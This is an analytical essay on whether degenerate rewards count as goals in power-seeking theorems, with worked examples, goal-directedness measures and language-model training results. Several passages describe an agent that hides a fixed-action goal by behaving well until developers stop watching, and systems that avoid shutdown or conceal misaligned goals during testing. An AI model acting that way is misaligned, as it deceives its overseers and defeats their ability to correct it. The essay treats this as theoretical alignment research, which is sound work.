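Suppose that ten states form a row, with Start at one end and Shutdown at the other. The agent has four actions. "Forward" moves it one state along, "back" moves it one state back, "wait" leaves it where it is, and "off" takes it straight to Shutdown. It can't leave Shutdown, but it can still choose actions there and collect any reward for them. A policy picks one of four actions in each of ten states, so there are 4^10 = 2^20 policies, or about a million. Judged by their return from Start at γ = 0.9, the three rewards have these scores:

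- Every policy is optimal under a constant reward. The share is 1 and the score is 0 bits.
- A reward for going forward has only one optimal policy. Going forward takes the agent through all ten states, and choosing anything else in any of them loses a reward. The share is 1 in 2^20 and the score is 20 bits.
- Under a reward for Shutdown, a policy is optimal if it chooses "off" at Start, whatever it would do elsewhere. A quarter of policies do this, so the score is 2 bits.

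By this count, repeating one action is the most demanding goal of the three. But the result depends on treating "always go forward" as one of 2^20 (about a million) equally likely policies. If half the weight is instead on the four policies that repeat a single action, and the other half is spread evenly over all 2^20, "always go forward" has a weight of just over 1/8 and its score falls to about 3 bits.

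In another environment, nine locked doors separate the agent from Shutdown. Only one of the four actions opens each door, the correct actions follow no pattern, and any wrong action sends the agent back to Start. A policy must choose the correct action in all nine states to reach Shutdown, so the share of policies that reach it is 1 in 4^9.

| Reward | Score if all policies have equal weight | Score if half the weight is on repeating one action |
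|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Going forward | 20 bits | 3 bits |
| Shutdown, one step away | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Shutdown, behind nine doors | 18 bits | 19 bits |

The score also depends on the starting state. If a policy has to be optimal from every state in the row, the score for Shutdown rises from 2 bits to 17. A reward for "wait" gets 20 bits under the same requirement, but only 2 if the agent begins at Start, because the agent never leaves that state.

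Kosoy's measure and a later one called maximum entropy goal-directedness make different choices about the baseline. Kosoy gives several versions of hers in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). One of them is

g′(π) = the maximum over U and M of [log(1/Pr(π′ does at least as well as π)) − K(U, M)].

Here U is a utility function, M is a universal machine that determines the agent's prior over environments, and K(U, M) is the number of bits needed to describe them both. The probability is for a policy π′ drawn from a simplicity prior over policies. Another version treats the prior over environments as known and replaces the logarithm with the description length of the simplest policy that does as well:

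g₀(π) = the maximum over U of [the smallest K(π′) among policies π′ that do at least as well as π − K(U)].

In both versions, the first term is large if success is hard, and the second penalizes contrived goals. A utility function that only rewards following π scores about zero in g₀, because describing it takes about as many bits as describing π.

These measures score policies, but the expression in brackets can also score a single reward. Suppose the constant reward takes 3 bits to describe, the reward for going forward 5, and the reward for Shutdown 8. If we use the last column of the table as a rough stand-in for a simplicity prior, and ignore M because the environment is known, the constant reward scores −3 bits, going forward −2, and nearby Shutdown −6. Only Shutdown behind nine doors has a positive score, at 11 bits.

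*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports that changing the machine used to measure complexity alters Kosoy's main version by at most a constant. She interprets that version as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. A constant difference is harmless for an agent that scores thousands of bits, but it could change which rewards pass when their scores are between −6 and 11.

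MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use uniformly random behaviour as their baseline. For every level of expected utility that is possible under U, they find the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible. They then ask how well the best of these policies predicts what the agent does:

MEG_U(π) = the maximum over π* of E_π[Σ (log π*(D) − log(1/n))].

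MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, and π* ranges over the maximally random policies. The sum is over all the agent's decisions. D is the action the agent takes in each decision, π*(D) is the probability of that action under π* in the agent's situation, and n is the number of available actions.

Their example is a mouse that can smell whether some cheese is to its left or its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the policy that best predicts its behaviour does the same. That policy predicts the mouse better than a coin flip by 0.19 in natural logarithms, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, or 1 bit.

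Over ten steps in the row of states, the optimal policies have MEG scores of 0 bits for the constant reward, 20 for the reward for going forward and 2 for the reward for nearby Shutdown, the same as in the equal-weight count. The score of 20 bits requires a utility function that can depend on actions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the class of utility functions is broad enough. They avoid this by choosing variables that exclude actions, which relies on the requirement that a goal concern outcomes. They mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative, but that wouldn't rule out the reward for going forward, because that reward is so simple.

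### Evidence of a goal and the choice of baseline

The 2 bits for nearby Shutdown reflect how easy it is to shut down in that environment. The same agent with the same reward gets 18 bits when nine doors are in the way. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as how much evidence a set of variables provides for goal-directedness, and they warn that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean the lack of a goal. A low score is therefore a weak reason to remove a reward from a theory about what agents want, particularly if the theory starts by assuming the agent has that reward.

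No threshold gives the intended results either. The mouse that always finds its cheese scores 1 bit, so any threshold high enough to exclude nearby Shutdown also excludes the mouse.

A more general objection is that all such measures depend on an arbitrary choice. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any system with outputs can look as if it has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° might have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock might have the goal of rolling down a hill. The zero reward fits any behavior. Dismissing some of these goals as meaningless requires a further principle, such as whether ascribing the goal is useful, and they argue that the choice of principle is arbitrary. They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work.

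*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) claims that MEG's definition has conceptual and technical problems. It concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations.

These objections weaken the case against fixed-action rewards much more than the case against constants. The broken thermostat is in effect an agent that repeats one action, and the score for going forward varies between 3 and 20 bits depending on the baseline. But a constant scores 0 bits however the baseline weights the policies, because they all do equally well.

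### How the three rewards fare

The results below assume that the run never ends, that the rewarded action is always available, and that nothing records the agent's actions.

| Requirement | Constant | Fixed action | Shutdown, one step away | Shutdown, complex environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks policies | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Concerns outcomes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
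| Shortens the description | fails | fails | fails | can pass |
| Few policies do as well | fails | depends on the baseline | fails if the threshold is above 2 bits | can pass |

The constant reward meets only one of the four requirements, that a goal concern outcomes, and it does so only because it ignores everything, including the agent's actions. A shutdown reward meets all four when shutdown is behind enough doors, so excluding shutdown rewards in every case would require some other reason.

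Relaxing the assumptions helps the other two rewards qualify as goals, because an elaborate policy may be needed when a constant reward stops at shutdown or a button might break. The same one-line reward program can therefore meet the last two requirements in one environment and fail them in another.

Counting a reward as a goal only when it is hard to achieve causes a problem for the claim about power, because it excludes many cases in which the agent has no need for tools or extra options. The shutdown reward, for example, is excluded when the off switch is within reach and included when the agent may have to break a lock. The criterion isn't defined in terms of power, but it tends to keep the cases in which gaining power is useful.

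### Close relatives that survive

Some rewards that pass a principled test may behave almost the same as those it rules out. One example, in the row of ten states, is a reward of 1 in every state except the seventh, where it is 0. Only 1 policy in 4,096 enters the seventh state from Start, because doing so requires choosing "forward" in each of the first six states. All the other policies are optimal. This reward ranks policies, but it scores only about 0.00035 bits.

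A threshold of 1 bit would remove it, along with many ordinary goals of avoiding something. For example, almost any way of living achieves the goal of not having your house burn down, but you may care about that goal more than any other.

Together, these near-constants can have substantial weight. In an environment with a million states, naming the exception takes about 20 bits, which divides each reward's weight by about a million, but there are a million such rewards, so these two factors roughly cancel. If the instruction that introduces an exception takes another 5 bits, the rewards together have about 1/32 of the constant's weight. Rewards with two or three exceptions add more.

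Most of them also leave the agent indifferent between shutting down and waiting, the choice that matters here. In the five-state environment, suppose the exception is A and the agent maximises average reward. Going to A is worse than going to B, so the reward ranks policies. But shutting down is as good as waiting and then going to B, so the agent's first choice is still a tie. One could exclude every reward that ties on that choice, but the reason for excluding them would refer to power after all.

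MacDermott and colleagues found a related effect in a small grid world when they widened the goal from one square to as many as four. The optimal policy's score for its own reward fell as the goal became easier. But the score stayed high when they searched for the reward that best explained the same policy, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. An agent with an easy goal can therefore look as if it has a harder one, such as reaching only those squares.

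Shutdown rewards also closely resemble rewards for other goals. If we replace the nine doors with nine jobs that the agent has to do correctly, and make the last state "switched off with the work done", the goal becomes to finish one task and then stop. Only the names have changed, so any test based on just the states, transitions and rewards must treat the two goals alike. It would be hard to deny that the new one is a goal, since people give each other instructions like that every day.

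The goal of finishing the work and then stopping also supports the claim about power only in part. If someone might switch the agent off early, it has a reason to prevent that until the work is done, but none afterwards. A rule excluding every goal that mentions the agent's own operation would remove this goal along with the shutdown reward. Applied consistently, the rule would also exclude rewards for staying on, which support the claim. And since power-seeking as defined here includes staying in operation, the rule comes close to referring to power itself. Developers may have good reasons to build an agent that finishes its work and stops rather than one that only wants to stop, but those reasons come from what they need the agent for, not from the definition of a goal.

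## Ruling them out by how AI systems are made

Developers decide which AI systems to train and which to keep, so a theorist might be able to leave out degenerate rewards without settling what counts as a goal. The argument goes like this:

1. The claim that most goals favour power matters because of the capable systems that people build and keep.
2. A system with a degenerate goal does nothing in particular, repeats one action or switches itself off.
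3. People don't keep systems that behave like that.
4. A claim about the systems people keep can therefore ignore degenerate goals.

The first premise narrows the claim considerably. Turner and colleagues prove results about optimal policies and expect future work to extend the theory to the policies that real systems learn. Theorists may restrict the claim to systems that people keep, but then they have to find out what goals those systems have, and they can't learn this by counting reward functions. The restriction also leaves out systems that people discard, which could do serious harm before then.

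The third premise is the most plausible, since hardly anyone wants an idle or repetitive system. But people can only select systems by how they behave, so the argument works only if a degenerate goal shows in behaviour, as the second premise assumes. That assumption may be false, because an agent with a constant reward may keep doing useful work out of habit, and Goldstein and Robinson's shutdown-seeking system works so that people will let it shut down.

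An agent may also hide a fixed-action goal. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for each press of a useless button, with γ = 0.99. If it starts pressing at once, its developers scrap it after five presses, and its return is about 4.9. If it does its job for the first n steps, they stop watching and it can press forever, for a return of 0.99^n × 100, which is higher for any n up to 300. An agent with γ below 1/2 would start pressing immediately and get caught. Selection therefore tends to remove the impatient agent, which has no reason to protect itself, and to miss the patient one, which may have such a reason.

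### Why a constant reward trains nothing

Constant rewards face another obstacle, because a developer who trains a system with one gets no improvement. Many training methods adjust a network's parameters θ in the direction that raises its expected return J. If π(τ) is the probability that the network produces the run τ, and R(τ) is the return of that run, the direction is

∇J = E[R(τ) ∇log π(τ)].

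The term ∇log π(τ) is the change in the parameters that makes the run τ more likely, so runs with high returns get the strongest push. If every run has the same return c, then

∇J = c × E[∇log π(τ)] = c × Σ π(τ) × ∇π(τ)/π(τ) = c × ∇Σ π(τ) = c × ∇1 = 0.

The last step holds because the probabilities of all runs add up to 1 whatever the parameters are.

For example, suppose an agent makes a single choice, going left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and its only parameter is the probability of going left. The value of ∇log π is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for left and −1/0.2 = −5 for right. Weighted by these probabilities, the average is 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.

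The same is true of every trivial reward, since J is equal for all policies and so has no slope. This doesn't hold for a constant reward that stops when the run ends, because the return depends on how long the agent lasts.

A constant reward makes the average update zero, but individual updates can still change the policy. For example, if the policy goes left in a single run, a reward of 1 makes left more likely, so a policy trained on few runs can drift at random. Developers usually subtract an average reward before computing the update, which makes every update zero if all the rewards are equal.

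This derivation doesn't rule out fixed-action or shutdown rewards. If an agent gets a reward of 1 for going left and 0 otherwise, and goes left with probability p, its expected reward per step is p, and training will push p towards 1. An agent can learn to press an off button in the same way. If trained systems don't have these goals, it is because developers don't train for them or training for something else doesn't produce them by accident.

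### Equal and random rewards in language-model training

Developers often train language models on problems with answers that a program can check. One common method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each question and gives each answer an "advantage":

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns −1, and 12 out of 16 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all 16 are correct, every answer has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

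*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes a training system that discards such questions. As a model improves, it gets every answer right on more questions, so it learns from fewer of the questions in each batch. The system keeps sampling until the batch contains only questions with both right and wrong answers. Adding this step raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. The researchers added it after several other changes, so the size of the gain may depend on the order.

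These developers discard constant rewards because they waste training effort, a practical reason unrelated to power. But what they discard are questions on which the model's answers all happen to get the same reward, and the reward function as a whole still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The result doesn't show what goals a trained model has.

Random rewards gave a more surprising result. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and changed only the reward rule. After 300 training steps, they measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

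| What earns a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Any answer written inside a box | 13.8 |
| Nothing, so the reward is always 0 | none |

Lowering the probability of a random reward to 0.001 still gave similar gains, though training took a different amount of time. When the probability was exactly 0, the model didn't change, as the derivation predicts. A reward of 1 for every answer would also give no answer an advantage.

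Random rewards should also have no effect on average. They don't depend on the answer, so the average update is the average advantage times E[∇log π], which is zero. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* did not settle why random rewards still produced gains, but a later version attributes them to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can change a probability.

*DAPO* calculates that a typical limit of 20 per cent would let a word with a probability of 0.9 rise to 1.08. No probability can exceed 1, so the upper limit never applies to that word, but the lower limit does, at 0.72. A word with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 and fall only to 0.008. Random pushes up and down therefore tend to favour words that were already likely, which strengthens the model's existing habits.

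One such habit was writing Python code while reasoning, although the model couldn't run it. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers contained code, and 60.9 per cent of those were right, compared with 28 per cent of the answers without code. After training, even with uninformative rewards, over 90 per cent of its answers contained code. Models from the Llama and OLMo families, which had different habits, mostly gained little from such rewards or got worse.

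Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain is better reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gain to data contamination (the model had already seen test problems), and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes changes inside the network that activate memorised answers. On a competition set written after the models' knowledge cutoff, Shao and colleagues found that the weak and spurious rewards changed the score by only −0.4 to 4.5 points. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), using training data described as uncontaminated, finds that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

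Under any of these explanations, a reward that ignores what the model does can produce a model that people would want to keep. A constant reward can't improve a model, but it leaves the model with whatever abilities and goals it already had.

### A training reward is not automatically a goal

Constants make poor training rewards because their gradient is zero. But the selection argument is meant to show that trained systems don't have constant goals, and this follows only if we also assume that a system adopts its training reward as its goal.

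Turner now rejects that assumption. In a note on the post that contains his lower bound, he calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals. He argues that a reward often works more like a learning rate, which controls how strongly one piece of experience changes the network. In a second note, from 2024, he says he no longer endorses the post. He still considers its technical explanations correct, but its speculation seems wrong to him, including the suggestion that systems which hide their goals would be common.

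Turner also changed his mind about optimal policies. In an earlier forum exchange, Ngo argued that the best possible policy in anything like the real world is impossibly complex and has little bearing on the systems people train. Turner replied that a simplified model is a reasonable place to start. He later wrote that Ngo had been right, and that failing to listen had made his own work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for utility functions that a system represents internally and uses to plan.

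On this view, the question about degenerate rewards still applies, but to goals that form inside a system. Ngo suggested that neural networks might be very good at learning rules about how to act and very bad at learning to plan for outcomes. If so, systems trained on almost any reward would do well without developing a reason to seek power. Such a system would resemble the agent in Shah's construction, except that its policy would be useful and people would keep the system.

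### Selection also removes power-seeking goals

A developer who scraps idle systems will also scrap one that copies itself to other computers or blocks its off switch during a test. An argument that leaves out degenerate goals because developers select against them must therefore apply the same selection to power-seeking goals.

Suppose that out of 1,000 candidate systems, 600 have degenerate goals, 300 have goals that favour power, and 100 have useful goals that don't. Removing only the degenerate ones leaves 400 systems, of which 300, or 75 per cent, have goals that favour power. If testing also catches and removes nine out of ten of those 300, 130 systems remain, and 30 of them, or 23 per cent, have goals that favour power.

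Testing may miss them, however. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with misaligned goals would behave well while it expected people to penalise bad behaviour. It would get high rewards in training, which would reinforce the goals that led it to behave well. The patient button-presser follows the same strategy. If most power-seeking systems can do this, selection may raise their share rather than lower it, depending on how good the tests are.

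Selection also leaves little for the simplicity prior to do. If k(R) is the probability that developers keep a system with goal R, the weight of R among the systems they keep is proportional to

P(R) × k(R).

Suppose the constant goal takes 5 bits to describe and the goal developers want takes 45. The prior then gives the constant goal about a trillion times as much weight. If developers keep every system with the goal they want and only one in a million with the constant goal, the constant goal still has about a million times as much weight among the systems they keep.

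Developers choose a task and train a system to do it, rather than drawing goals from a simplicity prior and discarding the failures. If training is strong enough to make constant goals rare, it also determines most of the other goals' probabilities. A theorist therefore can't use training to rule out the unwanted rewards and then use the simplicity prior to assign probabilities to the rest.

### Goals compatible with training

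Training doesn't completely determine a system's goal. The earlier argument about unfamiliar situations, from *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023), starts from the goals that training leaves open. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's actions are best in the situations it met during training, and Krakovna and Kramar treat each of these functions as equally likely.

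One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin that, during training, is always at the end of the level. The goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end fit this training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It had passed its training with a goal its developers didn't want.

In the main result, the agent meets a new situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. One action leads to shutdown, and the others lead to states where it can keep collecting rewards. Because none of these states appeared in training, swapping their rewards doesn't affect whether a goal is compatible with training. If n of the states can replace shutdown in such a swap, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, the share is at least 90 per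 cent.

A state qualifies if the agent can visit it often enough that the discounted number of visits exceeds 1. If the agent needs ten steps to reach a state and can then stay there, that number is about 3.9 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.13 at γ = 0.7. A more patient agent, meaning one with a higher γ, therefore has more alternatives to shutdown.

Krakovna and Kramar treat shutdown less favourably than Turner and colleagues do. They assume that no reward is negative and that the agent visits the shutdown state, and collects its reward, only once. At γ = 0.9, the agent prefers shutdown only if its reward is more than ten times that of a state the agent can enter immediately and never leave. Under a positive constant reward, the agent therefore does better by avoiding shutdown, and only a constant of zero leaves it indifferent. Their definition of the compatible set doesn't specify whether an action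 that ties for best counts as best. If ties count, constant rewards belong to the set because they fit any behaviour.

Krakovna and Kramar's set also contains goals that selection can't remove. A reward for doing the job in familiar situations, combined with a large reward for the unseen shutdown state, leads to perfect behaviour in training. This combined reward needs a longer program than the shutdown reward alone, so a simplicity prior would give it less weight, but they don't use one. The developers would keep this system and discover its second goal only when it encountered the new situation.

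### Thorstad's criticism and a reply

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) makes the strongest criticism of applying such theorems to real systems. One of his objections is that the theorems are "designer-neutral", meaning they assume almost nothing about the people who build the systems. He argues that we want to know what happens given the choices designers will actually make. Choosing a good reward may be difficult, but that claim needs a separate argument.

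He gives the example of someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Under most permutations of the correct moral values, helping her is not the best option, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to attack her.

He also asks what the permutations are supposed to represent. An agent acts only on the goal it has, so permuted versions matter only on the assumption that designers or environments could easily have given it one of them instead. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the results to many agents that don't act optimally, as long as changing a parameter can redirect them towards other outcomes. They speculate that different reward settings would train different internal goals. Thorstad answers that this speculation goes well beyond what they prove.

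Another of his examples replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. If we accept this, designers could make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all these states about equally, but then we would have to predict behaviour from how agents evaluate states, and counting the states would not be enough.

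In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney responds to Thorstad. He proves that an agent with a random utility function over final outcomes is more likely to choose one option over another if the first makes available every outcome the second does and more.

Tarsney replies to the point about designers that the result describes a default tendency, which training might remove. The result supports concern about AI only if developers can't be very confident that they have removed the tendency before deploying a system, and he is unsure how hard that will be. The reply seems fair, but it makes the practical conclusion depend on facts about training, which is much of what Thorstad asked for.

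Tarsney's proof doesn't cover a simplicity prior. It requires that permuting a utility function never changes its probability, so a goal of reaching Shutdown must be as likely as a goal of reaching A, even if one has a shorter program. Selection by developers also breaks this condition, because developers prefer some of the permuted goals to others. Tarsney also gives constant utility functions a probability of zero, because he holds that a system with one has no final goals. This excludes them by definition, like the first of the four requirements for a goal, and he doesn't extend the exclusion to shutdown.

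Excluding degenerate goals because of selection isn't ad hoc, since the reason for doing so doesn't depend on the conclusion about power. But it is a prediction about what developers train, what they can detect and what they find useful, and it may hold for some kinds of reward and fail for others. The case against constant training rewards is very strong because it follows from the mathematics of training. The case against shutdown goals depends much more on what developers want, and would disappear if they adopted Goldstein and Robinson's proposal.
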